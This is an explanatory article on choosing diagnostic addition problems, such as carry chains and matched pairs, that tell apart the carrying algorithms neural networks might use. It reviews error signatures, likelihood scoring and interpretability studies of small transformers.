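# Test inputs that tell apart the arithmetic algorithms a neural network might be using

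## How addition works and what a wrong answer can show

Large language models and much smaller neural networks can add whole numbers, although no programmer gave them a method for doing it. Training adjusts a network's internal weights until its outputs match the examples in the training data. The resulting procedure for adding is spread across millions or billions of weights, so nobody can read it directly. Researchers can investigate it by tracing or altering the network's activity, or by giving the network sums and studying its mistakes. Studying mistakes takes less effort, and it works on models whose developers keep the internals private. But it depends heavily on the choice of sums, because two very different procedures can give the same answers to all but a handful of problems.

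### Adding by columns

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the example 147 + 255. The school method adds the digits column by column, starting at the right. In the ones column, 7 + 5 is 12, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1. In the tens column, 4 + 5 plus the carried 1 is 10, which gives the digit 0 and another carry of 1. In the hundreds column, 1 + 2 plus the carried 1 is 4, so the answer is 402.

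| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry in | Column total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7, 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The *column sum* is the sum of the digits in one column before any carry is added. For two numbers, it ranges from 0 to 18. The *column total* is the column sum plus the carry from the column to the right. We number the columns from 0 at the right and write t<sub>i</sub> for the sum of column i, c<sub>i</sub> for its incoming carry and T<sub>i</sub> for its total, so T<sub>i</sub> = t<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>i</sub>. The digit to write in column i is the remainder when T<sub>i</sub> is divided by 10, and the carry into the next column, c<sub>i+1</sub>, is T<sub>i</sub> divided by 10 and rounded down. The ones column has no incoming carry, so c<sub>0</sub> = 0.

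Nearly all the difficulty comes from columns with a column sum of 9, which send a carry to the left only if they receive one from the right. A column with a sum of 8 or less never sends a carry, because the most it can receive is 1, and a column with a sum of 10 or more always sends one. A carry that travels through one or more columns that sum to 9 is called a *carry chain*. In 147 + 255, the chain starts in the ones, passes through the tens and ends in the hundreds. Only ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits, nine in ten columns send or don't send a carry regardless of what happens to their right.

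### Writing the first digit first

147 + 252 is 399, and 147 + 253 is 400. In this case, increasing the last digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the answer.

People adding on paper don't notice this difficulty because they write the last digit first. A language model normally writes its answer in reading order, so it has to produce the 4 of 402 before the other digits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state the difference as two lemmas in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. Any procedure that writes the most significant digit first needs every digit of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the last digit first needs, at each step, only the two digits in that column and the carry from the previous one.

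They then trained small transformers (the transformer is the network design behind today's language models) to add numbers of up to three digits. With the answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When they reversed the digits of the answer, so that 128 + 367 came out as 594, the same design went from very poor to essentially perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. The usual order makes the rule harder to learn, but left-to-right addition is still possible. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers that write their answers in the usual order and still get long carry chains right.

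When the model starts to write, every digit of both numbers is in the prompt. But the model can do only a limited amount of computation, because of how it produces text.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a digit, or a group of digits. A *forward pass* runs the text so far through all the network's layers and produces one token. That token is added to the text, and the network runs again. Because the number of layers is fixed, each pass can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. In a carry chain, each step depends on the one before, and the pass that produces the first digit of the answer has to account for the whole chain.

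The number of passes a model needs to write an answer depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token and so need three passes for 402. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which writes 402 as a single token and so must determine all three digits in one pass.

### Answering at once, writing out steps, calling a calculator

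The same model can arrive at a sum in quite different ways, depending on what the experimenter allows.

A neural network can answer an addition problem immediately. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of up to 100 digits with the instruction "Write just the answer."

A model can write out steps before its answer, which is called *chain of thought*, or a *scratchpad* when the steps follow a set format. In the simpler of the two scratchpads that Lee and colleagues used, the steps for 128 + 367 record a 5 with a carry of 1, then a 9 with no carry, then a 4 with no carry, before giving the answer, 495. Once a carry is written, later passes can read it, so no single pass has to work through a whole chain of carries.

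A model can also call a calculator. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. It still made some errors, but these came from not using the tool or from miscopying its result, so they don't show how the network adds.

A model can do much better when it writes out steps than when it answers at once. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared the two conditions on 800 school word problems that each take several operations. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from 2024, solved 23.1% of them when a short output limit left no room for working, and 91.1% when it could write steps. These are word problems rather than bare sums, so the gap doesn't measure carrying, but it does show that test results from one condition may not hold in the other.

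There is also direct evidence that the model does new computation as it writes out its steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, an October 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B, used short problems with an intermediate value on the way to the answer. In a check on 40 pairs of problems, the experimenters overwrote the network's internal state at positions before the written steps, from the twelfth layer on. The intermediate value in the written steps never changed, so the model seems to have computed it while writing rather than retrieved a value it had prepared earlier. The check was small and was not part of the study's registered plan.

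A model's own account of its method can't replace a test. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 directly, one path through the network approximates the answer while another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got 95, however, the model describes carrying the 1.

A model's written steps can also play no part in producing its answer. Lee and colleagues trained one network on scratchpads in which random digits replaced the correct column digits and carries, leaving only the final answers correct. The network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, and its correct answers can't have come from the random digits. Part of the benefit of steps may come from the extra tokens themselves. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning,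 points out that each token gives the model another forward pass, whatever the token means. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a sensible test, which compares the model's direct answer with what it writes after its own steps, after correct steps supplied by the experimenter, after steps with one small error, and after irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helps as much as the correct steps, the benefit doesn't come from the written carries.

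Reasoning models write out steps in a hidden phase before the visible reply, so a short output limit no longer guarantees a direct answer. Kurtulush leaves them out for this reason. Similarly, an instruction to write just the answer limits what the user sees but may not stop the model from working through steps first. An error from GPT-5 under that instruction is therefore harder to interpret than one from Mistral-7B.

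### The sum and the way of getting it

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr used the example of a cash register adding up prices to distinguish what a machine computes from how it computes it. What it computes is a *function*, a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7, whatever numerals anyone uses and whatever happens inside the machine. How it computes the function is an *algorithm*, a particular way of representing the numbers and a particular series of steps. Many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, some electronic adding circuits make each column wait for the carry from its neighbour, as a schoolchild does, while others use extra circuitry to work out the carries in advance. Both kinds give identical sums, but the first takes longer.

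A network can add correctly without using the method taught in school, which starts with the least significant digit. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to add four numbers learn the most significant digit first and the least significant last, even when they have to write the digits in the opposite order. The order in which a network learns the digits may differ from the order in which it computes them once trained, but the result is still a reason not to assume that it uses the school method.

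Marr proposed identifying the algorithm at work by looking at its failures, because "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio had devised an algorithm for combining the images from two eyes, but they were persuaded mainly by evidence from experiments on human perception that the brain used a different one.

Correct answers are poor evidence of which algorithm a network uses. Every correct algorithm gives 402 for 147 + 255, and many flawed ones do well on other problems. For example, a procedure that ignores carries still gets 231 + 124 = 355 right, because no column needs a carry.

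Suppose a model answers 302. The ones digit, 2, is correct. The tens digit, 0, is also correct, which in column addition means the carry from the ones was added, because without it the tens digit would be 9. The hundreds digit is 3, the result when no carry is added, so the carry from the tens to the hundreds was lost. If the carry from the ones had been lost instead, the tens column would have produced no carry and the answer would have been 392. An answer of 412 is a different kind of mistake. Its hundreds digit is correct, so the carry from the tens was added, and no lost carry can turn the 0 in the tens into a 1. But 412 is the correct answer to 157 + 255, so a misread digit would explain it.

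The error pattern in 302 also occurs in trained models. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer transformer that answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. It carried the 1 from the ones to the tens, but not from the tens to the hundreds.

Answering 302 to 147 + 255 suggests a lost carry but doesn't prove it. A model would also write 302 if it dropped the 1 in 147, making the problem 47 + 255, or misread the 2 in 255 as a 1, making it 147 + 155. Even if the model did lose a carry, it could have been working from the right and lost it, or working from the left and never looked past the tens column. Testing the model on 147 + 221 = 368 can rule out some of these explanations. This problem has no carries, so a model that tends to misread leading digits should still make mistakes on it, while a model that tends to lose carries should not.

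Telling apart the four main accounts of how networks add requires this kind of test on a larger scale. Quirke and colleagues argue that small transformers can learn an exact column procedure that resolves every carry, however long the chain. Baeumel and colleagues think that language models predict a carry from only the next column to the right, and guess when that isn't enough. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that the procedure is sound but noisy, because a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it, sometimes to the wrong side. In the fourth account, models combine partial rules, like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or periodic codes, like the helix on which numbers lie according to Kantamneni and Tegmark in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

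All four accounts allow a model to get most sums right. Which problems would tell them apart?

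## Deriving predictions and choosing inputs that separate candidates

A problem can distinguish two accounts of how a network adds only if they predict different answers or different error rates. "The model looks one digit ahead" is too vague to predict an answer to 246 + 155. A *candidate algorithm* is a procedure that a network might be using, specified precisely enough for a computer to work out its answer to any problem. A *diagnostic input* is a problem on which at least two candidates make different predictions.

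The method has five steps:

1. Write each candidate as a program that takes a problem and returns a probability for every possible answer.
2. Run all the programs over the whole range of problems, or over a large sample if the range is too big.
3. Keep the problems on which the programs disagree, plus some on which they all agree.
4. Write down the predictions, the scoring rule and the number of problems before testing the network.
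5. Test the network, and compare how probable each program made the answers that the network gave.

*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar sequence for experiments on people, in which the experimenters check the design on simulated data before they recruit anyone.

### Four rules on four problems

The simplest candidates compute each digit in the usual way, from its column sum and carry, and differ only in how they set c<sub>i</sub>, the carry into column i.

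- **Exact:** the carry is 1 if the column *total* to the right is 10 or more.
- **No carry:** the carry is always 0.
- **Adjacent column:** the carry is 1 if the column *sum* to the right is 10 or more. Any carry into that column is ignored.
- **One-digit lookahead:** the same as the adjacent-column rule, except that when the column sum to the right is 9, the carry is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

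The adjacent-column rule fits the one-layer transformer that answered 555 + 446 with 0901. Quirke and colleagues describe that network with two formulas, one for the last digit of each column sum and one for whether the column's two digits add up to at least 10 without an incoming carry. The lookahead rule comes from Baeumel and colleagues. Their formula computes the carry out of the next column twice, once for the smallest possible incoming carry and once for the largest, then picks one of the two results at random. When adding two numbers, the results differ only if the digits in that column sum to 9.

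Turning a formula into a program can expose choices that a description in words leaves open. The ones column can't receive a carry because no column lies to its right, but the lookahead formula makes no exception for it. Taken literally, the formula gives either 359 or 369 for 231 + 128, because the ones digits sum to 9. A version with an exception for the ones column always gives 359, so this input can separate the two candidates.

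The choice makes no difference to the four problems below, which Baeumel and colleagues give as examples of different carry patterns.

| Problem | Exact | No carry | Adjacent column | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 355 | 355 | 355 | 355 |
| 236 + 125 | 361 | 351 | 361 | 361 |
| 246 + 155 | 401 | 391 | 301 | 301 or 401 |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | 398 | 398 | 398 or 498 |

All four rules agree on 231 + 124. Like 147 + 221, it has no carries and serves to catch other kinds of error.

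The input 236 + 125 separates the no-carry rule from the other candidates. An answer of 361 shows that the carry from the ones reached the tens, but it doesn't show whether the network handles longer chains of carries.

The exact, no-carry and adjacent-column rules give three different answers to 246 + 155. But the lookahead rule can give either 301, as the adjacent-column rule does, or 401, as the exact rule does, so a single answer can't identify it.

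On 256 + 142, only the lookahead rule can produce 498. An answer of 398 counts slightly against the lookahead rule, because that rule gives 398 only half the time and the other rules always give it.

A batch of similar problems can separate candidates that a single problem can't. If a network gets a hundred problems like 246 + 155, it should miss all of them if it uses the adjacent-column rule, about half if it uses the lookahead rule, and none if it uses the exact rule. On a hundred problems like 256 + 142, only the lookahead rule should produce errors, again on about half, and always with a hundreds digit that is one too high. An *error signature* is the pattern of which problems fail, at which digit, in which direction and how often.

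The 50% has to appear across a hundred different problems. Baeumel and colleagues ran their models at a low temperature, which makes a model give nearly the same output every time, so asking for 246 + 155 a hundred times is little better than asking once.

### Allowing for slips

Except where the lookahead rule guesses, each program in the table gives one answer a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0. If a network answers 356 to 231 + 124 just once, that mistake refutes all four, however well one of them fits the network's other answers.

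The remedy is to give each candidate a small *slip rate*, the probability that it produces something other than its main answer. For example, a candidate might assign 98% probability to its main answer and split the remaining 2% among the others. Valentin and colleagues note that many sciences use deterministic models with added noise. Problems like 231 + 124 are good for estimating the rate because the candidates all predict the same answer. The experimenter should then fix the rate before the main test, because raising it afterwards could explain away any number of a candidate's wrong predictions.

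The comparison also depends on how the program distributes the 2% it allows for slips. Suppose a network answers 301 to 246 + 155. The adjacent-column rule gave that answer a probability of 98%. If the exact rule spreads its slips evenly over the 899 other three-digit numbers, 301 is about 44,000 times as likely under the adjacent-column rule. But networks may be more prone to small mistakes than to random ones. If the exact rule's slips always change one digit of 401 by one, only five wrong answers are possible, and the factor falls to 245. It is safer to check that the conclusion still holds when assuming the kind of slip that favours the rival rule.

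### Why random problems are weak tests

Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the probability that k given columns all sum to 9 is 10<sup>−k</sup>, or one in a hundred for two columns and one in 100,000 for five.

A carry starts in the ones and passes through the tens only when the ones digits sum to at least 10, which 45 of the 100 possible pairs do, and the tens digits sum to 9. Both conditions hold in only 4.5% of random problems. About 87% of random three-digit problems contain a carry, so random testing would quickly expose a network that never carries. But it rarely includes the cases that separate the exact rule from the adjacent-column rule.

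Longer numbers make this worse. In a million random six-digit problems, only four or five contain a carry that starts in the ones and passes through all five other columns. A network that got only these wrong would still be more than 99.999% accurate. Quirke and colleagues found that their early models did fail on long chains, and added more examples of them to the training data. An experimenter can build test problems with long carry chains by choosing the column sums first and then filling in random digits that produce them.

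The rarity of these cases also affects the predicted overall accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the lookahead rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 comes up in 10% of columns, while 0 and 18 each come up in 1%. The predicted accuracy should therefore be 95%. The first-digit accuracies they measured range from 94.6% to 98.0%, so the correction changes how well the rule appears to fit. Running the program on the actual test problems would have avoided the issue.

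Counting carries is also a poor way to find hard cases. 678 + 567 has three carries in a row, but the digits in each column add up to at least 10 without an incoming carry, so the adjacent-column rule correctly gives 1245. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008) makes the same distinction for binary numbers, where adding 0101 and 1111 produces two chains of length two rather than one of length four.

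Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, sorted problems by their carries. They trained small transformers on sums of up to five digits and tested one of them on random 20-digit sums. It got 57% right. Almost all its failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row, and further carries made no difference. But they count the run of carries in 678 + 567 the same way as a true chain, so the result doesn't distinguish the exact rule from the adjacent-column rule. Also, over 98% of random 20-digit sums have two carries in a row, so nearly all failures would fall in that group whatever caused them. They also plot accuracy at each number of carries, which is more informative.

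### How much evidence one problem gives

The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it assigned to the answers the network later produced. Comparing two candidates means dividing one likelihood by the other.

Suppose that, on problems whose tens digits sum to 9, the lookahead rule predicts a wrong hundreds digit 50% of the time, and the exact rule, with its slips, predicts one 2% of the time. An error is then 25 times as likely under the lookahead rule as under the exact rule (0.50 / 0.02), and a correct answer is about half as likely (0.50 / 0.98). These factors multiply over several problems, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms, which give the evidence in *nats*. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Each error adds 3.22 nats in favour of the lookahead rule, and each correct answer adds 0.67 nats against it.

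If the lookahead rule is right, half the answers will be errors, and the average evidence from one targeted problem is

0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.02) + 0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.98) = 1.61 − 0.34 = 1.27 nats.

In a random problem, the tens digits sum to 9 only one time in ten. The other nine times, both rules predict the same thing, so the answer provides no evidence. The average is therefore 0.1 × 1.27, or about 0.13 nats per problem, if the experimenter scores the two kinds of problem separately. An experimenter who looks only at overall accuracy, where the rules predict 93.2% and 98%, gets about 0.04 nats per problem.

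Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats. On average, reaching those odds takes five or six targeted problems, about 54 random problems scored by type, or about 190 scored by overall accuracy.

In practice, a test needs enough problems that chance is unlikely to lead to the wrong conclusion. With twenty targeted problems, the likelihoods favour the lookahead rule if the network makes four or more errors and the exact rule if it makes three or fewer. A network that followed the lookahead rule would make three or fewer errors in about one in 800 tests. One that followed the exact rule but slipped on 2% of problems would make four or more in about one in 1,700. Twenty problems are therefore enough for this pair of candidates, but separating candidates that predict error rates of 5% and 2% would take far more.

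The experimenter can check such a plan by simulation, as Valentin and colleagues recommend. A program that follows the lookahead rule without slips has about a 36% chance of getting the hundreds digit right on all of twenty random problems, in which case the exact rule would also fit its answers perfectly. With twenty targeted problems, the chance is about one in a million. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* found a similar confusion in simulated learning experiments. With simple hand-made designs, the analysis often attributed data from a complex model to a simpler one, because both fitted about equally well and the scoring method penalised complexity.

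### When the best problem depends on the answer

Statisticians have worked on this kind of choice since the 1960s. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguish research that seeks the mechanism behind a phenomenon from research that only aims to estimate its output. To find a mechanism, they propose repeatedly choosing the experiment that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is right, then updating the probabilities of the models. According to *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed a simpler rule in 1965, which is to test next wherever the predictions of two models differ most.

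Atkinson and Fedorov formalized this idea in 1975 as *T-optimality*. The experimenter assumes that one model is true and looks for the design that makes its predictions differ most from the rival's, even after the rival's adjustable settings are chosen to make that difference as small as possible. The original criterion uses the squared difference between predictions. A later version for outcomes such as right and wrong uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, according to *Hybrid algorithms for generating optimal designs for discriminating multiple nonlinear models*. This is the average calculated above as 1.27 nats.

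Finding the best design for telling models apart usually requires knowing in advance which model is true and what its settings are. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* calls this circularity the crucial problem. In the addition example, a targeted problem gives 1.27 nats on average if the lookahead rule is right, but only 0.60 if the exact rule is. It makes sense to plan for the lower figure, which means using about twelve problems rather than five or six to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

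Unknown settings are a bigger problem for the noisy candidate that Wen and colleagues propose. In this candidate, the network estimates and rounds the *carry potential*, the combined value of the columns to the right of a digit, measured in units of that digit's column. For the hundreds digit of 246 + 155, it is (46 + 55) / 100, or 1.01. A carry is due when the potential reaches 1, so even a little noise can make the network miss this carry.

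Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration). The noisy candidate then predicts errors on 42% of problems like 246 + 155, which is hard to distinguish from the lookahead rule's 50%. The problem 259 + 149 separates the two better. Its tens digits also sum to 9, so the lookahead rule still predicts 50%, but its potential is 1.08, so the noisy candidate predicts only about 5%. If the standard deviation were 0.5, however, the noisy candidate would predict errors more than 40% of the time on both problems, and neither would separate the candidates well.

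A pair of problems can get around this. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes a method from perception research that looks for two stimuli on which one model's response stays the same while the other's changes as much as possible. For addition, 247 + 158 and 252 + 153 are such a pair. Both have a carry potential of 1.05, so the noisy candidate predicts the same hundreds-digit error rate for both, however large the noise. But the tens digits sum to 9 in the first and 10 in the second, so the lookahead rule predicts 50% errors on the first and none, apart from slips, on the second.

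Even well-chosen inputs may not show which candidate is right. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, used an adaptive procedure to compare three formulas for how quickly people forget lists of words. The evidence clearly favoured one formula in two of their four experiments but couldn't rule out any in the other two. Each experiment combined results from five people, who may not all forget in the same way. Pooling is easier to avoid with networks, because a single network can answer thousands of new problems. Combining results from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B is unnecessary and could hide a difference between them.

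### Controls

Problems that differ in their carries usually differ in other ways too, but the pair 247 + 158 and 252 + 153 avoids most of these other differences. Both answers are 405, and each operand changes by only 5. A model that has trouble producing 405, or with numbers of that size, should do about equally badly on both.

Matching the answers matters because a carry that passes through a column always leaves a 0 there, since the column's digits add up to 9 and the carry makes 10. Long chains therefore tend to have answers like 100003, which a model with a bias towards round numbers could get right without following the carry. Chains that are easy to make up, such as 55555 + 44448, can also mislead because a network might treat repeated digits in a special way. The sum 27154 + 72849 has the same answer and the same chain without repeated digits. Familiar sums such as 250 + 150 are also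 poor tests, since a model may have memorized them.

When testing the effect of chain length, it is better to keep the number of digits fixed. Jelassi and colleagues point out that whole numbers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print, so a language model has had little practice with them. If an experimenter uses longer numbers to get longer chains, a fall in accuracy could come from the longer chains or from the unfamiliar numbers.

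How a tokenizer groups digits can affect accuracy more than the number of carries does. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number of carries. But when the tokenizer grouped digits from the left and the answer's length differed from that of the operands, the model always got the fourth digit wrong. None of the four rules in the table predicts this. Comparing candidates can only identify the best one on the list, and an error at an unexpected position is often the first sign that the list doesn't include the right algorithm.

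Scoring every digit reveals such errors. Marking answers only as right or wrong treats 301 and 411 as the same failure on 246 + 155, though the adjacent-column rule predicts only 301. Bie and colleagues compare each answer with the correct one from left to right and classify a carrying error by its first wrong digit. They count a *close carry* error when that digit is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or when it is one too low and that column totals 10.

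A signature also needs an estimate of how often it would match by chance. Bie and colleagues' second signature is for misalignment, where a model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right by up to ten places. They require the first six digits of the answer to match one of the 20 shifted sums. There are about a million possible six-digit openings, so a random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time. The close-carry signature is looser. A random wrong digit would match it about 2% of the time, because about 19% of columns of random digits total 9 or 10, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits. That is still low enough to be useful when a large share of a model's errors match.

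Finally, the test needs problems that the network hasn't seen, which is easy to arrange for small networks. Quirke and colleagues note that there are 10 billion five-digit problems, against about 10 million adjustable weights in their models, and that each training step used fresh examples. A network therefore can't reach high accuracy by memorising answers. Memorisation is a greater worry when language models add three-digit numbers, because there are only 810,000 such sums and nobody outside the developer can check which ones were in the training text.

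The candidate also needs to be tested on problems that weren't used to write it. If someone notices an odd pattern of errors and writes a program to reproduce it, they have shown only that the program fits those errors. Quirke and colleagues worked out their algorithm by studying trained networks, then ran separate tests that it could fail, and discarded earlier versions that did. A test that uses only the network's answers can do the same, with one set of problems for writing the candidate and setting its slip rate, and another for judging it.

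## The view that networks learn an exact column procedure

The best evidence that networks can learn an exact column procedure comes from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. These networks receive one digit per token, are trained on millions of problems, and are small enough that researchers can test one component at a time. The first network tested this way learned to add almost, but not quite, exactly.

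### A one-layer network and its errors

A transformer layer has *attention heads*, which copy information between positions in the text, and a *feed-forward layer*, which processes the information at each position. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a network with one layer and three heads to add five-digit numbers, and it got about 99% of problems right.

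Quirke and Barez found that the network computes each digit separately, one step before writing it. For the hundreds digit, one head supplies the last digit of the hundreds column's sum. Another indicates whether the tens digits sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9. The remaining head indicates whether the ones digits sum to 10 or more. The feed-forward layer then has only 60 combinations (10 × 3 × 2) to turn into digits, although they didn't confirm this last step by experiment.

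As a candidate algorithm, this is a *two-column rule*, in which the carry into a column is 1 if the column to its right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the next column to the right sums to 10 or more. The rule should fail only when a carry must pass through two or more columns that sum to 9, because no head attends far enough to the right. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it. The network handled 45 + 55 well but was unreliable on 445 + 555.

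The adjacent-column rule should fail more often, because it loses every carry that has to pass through even one column. But it matches the one-layer network's answer to 555 + 446, which was 0901.

| Test | Exact | Adjacent column | Two columns | One-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 + 55 | 100 | 000 | 100 | 100 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 | 0901 |
| Errors on random five-digit problems | 0% | 17.4% | 1.35% | 1.26% |

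The other two rows favour the two-column rule. A chain through two columns can start in any of three places in a five-digit problem, each with probability 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, so the two-column rule should fail on 1.35% of random problems. When Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a one-layer network again, it made 12,621 errors in a million problems, or 1.26%. A network using the adjacent-column rule would have made about 174,000 errors.

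The answer 0901 remains unexplained, since the two-column rule predicts 0001, but a single wrong answer is much weaker evidence than an error rate. The network may have been erratic on chains, as its uneven progress on them during training suggests, or 0901 may illustrate a simplified account of its method.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, report the same limit in another one-layer network. Each of its heads covers only three adjacent columns, which they say is too few for long chains. But they started with much the same division of addition into sub-tasks, so their agreement is only partly independent.

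### A carry with three values

*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025; first released in 2024 under another title and revised again in 2026) reports that training the one-layer network on more problems with long chains made it learn faster but no better. Adding a fourth and fifth head didn't help, and neither did extra text between the question and the answer, which gave the network more steps before its first digit. A network with two layers of two heads each also failed, and the smallest one that worked had two layers of three heads each.

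According to Quirke and colleagues, the larger network succeeds because it doesn't commit itself too early. It gives each column one of three carry values:

- **Yes**, if the digits sum to 10 or more.
- **No**, if they sum to 8 or less.
- **Uncertain**, if they sum to exactly 9.

Combining the values of two neighbouring columns gives the left value if it is yes or no, and the right value if the left is uncertain. An uncertain ones column becomes a no, because nothing can carry into it.

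Take 48352 + 21649, which is 70001.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Value alone | Value after combining | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2, 9 | 11 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 9 | Uncertain | Yes | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3, 6 | 9 | Uncertain | Yes | 0 |
| Thousands | 8, 1 | 9 | Uncertain | Yes | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 4, 2 | 6 | No | No | 7 |

Each column adds 1 to its own sum if the combined value of the column to its right is yes, so the ten-thousands digit is 6 + 1 = 7. If the last digit of the second number were 7 instead of 9, the ones column would also sum to 9. The combined values of the four columns on the right would then all be no, and the answer would be 69999.

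For any three neighbouring columns, combining the left pair first gives the same result as combining the right pair first. If the leftmost value is yes or no, that value is the result under both groupings. If it is uncertain, the result depends only on the other two. A network can therefore start combining columns from the left before it has the digits that determine their carries.

This helps because a transformer computes at every position in the text, and later positions can use the results. Quirke and colleagues traced this computation digit by digit in one five-digit addition network. On 48352 + 21649, the network would classify the hundreds column when it reads the 6 and the tens column when it reads the 4. It would combine the tens and ones when it reads the final 9, then bring in the remaining columns at the equals sign. The one-layer network did not use anything it computed before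 the equals sign.

Quirke and colleagues also wrote the procedure as an ordinary program, which added a million pairs of numbers without an error. That shows the procedure is correct, but only evidence from the networks themselves can show that they use it.

### Forty-six networks

The 2026 revision covers 46 small networks, of which 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. They handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases, such as the carry chains that their early networks had failed on. For addition, they changed randomly chosen digits in one of the numbers so that those columns summed to 9. The other 40% of the data stayed random.

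They then tested each network on a million problems per operation. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten errors per million on every operation they had learned. These include 13 of the addition-only networks, the largest of which adds 13-digit numbers, and 14 that both add and subtract. An automated search found the same addition sub-tasks in these 27 networks, although the components that carry them out differ.

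A test of a million problems is less demanding than it sounds when the numbers are long. If the problems were random, about 45 in a million five-digit problems would contain the longest possible chain, so a network that failed on those chains would be easy to spot. But a network working with 13-digit numbers could fail on every chain through six or more columns and still make only about three errors per million, few enough to count as accurate.

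The final training loss is some reassurance here, because the training data contained many more chains. *Loss* measures how little probability the network gave to the correct digits. For the 13-digit network, it averaged 0.000000063 per digit. A single wrong digit in a training batch of 64 problems would have made that batch's average more than ten thousand times higher. Accuracy on a separate set of long chains, reported by length, would be stronger evidence.

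### Which mechanisms the internal tests ruled out

Quirke and colleagues also sorted addition problems by the number of columns a carry passes through (the length of the carry chain), then checked which internal components the network needed for each group. They tested a component by replacing its output with either its average over many problems or its output on a different problem.

Copying gives a sharp test. Suppose that one problem needs a carry into the hundreds and another doesn't. If a component delivers that carry, then copying its output from the first problem into the second should raise the hundreds digit by one. Copying from a problem with the same carry should leave the digit alone, which provides a control. Quirke and colleagues ran these tests in depth on four networks, two that only add and two that also subtract. Their results support the three-valued procedure and rule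 out several simpler versions of it:

- **Storing every settled carry at the equals sign.** This would be a tidy arrangement, but the tests didn't find it. The settled carry appears later, at the positions where the network writes its answer.
- **Relying on one essential component.** Several components often deliver the same carry, so removing one may change nothing while removing the group changes the answer. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss some that matter.
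- **Simply reusing an earlier result.** One five-digit network already had the correct carry into the hundreds before it began its answer. It nevertheless worked out a carry again from the adjacent column, and used the earlier result only where the two differed. Quirke and colleagues suggest that it learned the direct calculation first and the correction later.
- **Adding a carry in proportion to its strength.** When they moved the internal carry signal gradually from no to yes, the digit didn't drift. It switched at a threshold.

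They also disabled everything except the components they had identified. The network could still add, so those components include everything essential to addition.

The tests don't show which component, if any, picks out the column that decides a chain. In the networks for longer numbers, the internal signals for carry and no carry lie closer together, which makes the source of a carry harder to trace. Only four of the 27 networks had the full set of copying tests, so the claim about all 27 rests mostly on the automated search.

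### Other networks that separate adding from carrying

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer networks that produce all the digits of an answer at once. He trained six of them on three-digit problems with answers below 1,000, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

Kruthoff's networks made no errors to analyze, so he induced some by disabling parts of the network. He sorted the problems into five classes, according to which columns needed a carry and whether one carry set off another. When he removed the final feed-forward layer, the networks still got each digit right at least 90% of the time on problems with no carries. But when only the ones column produced a carry, the tens digit was correct 10% of the time and exactly one too low the other 90%, which is close to what the no-carry rule predicts.

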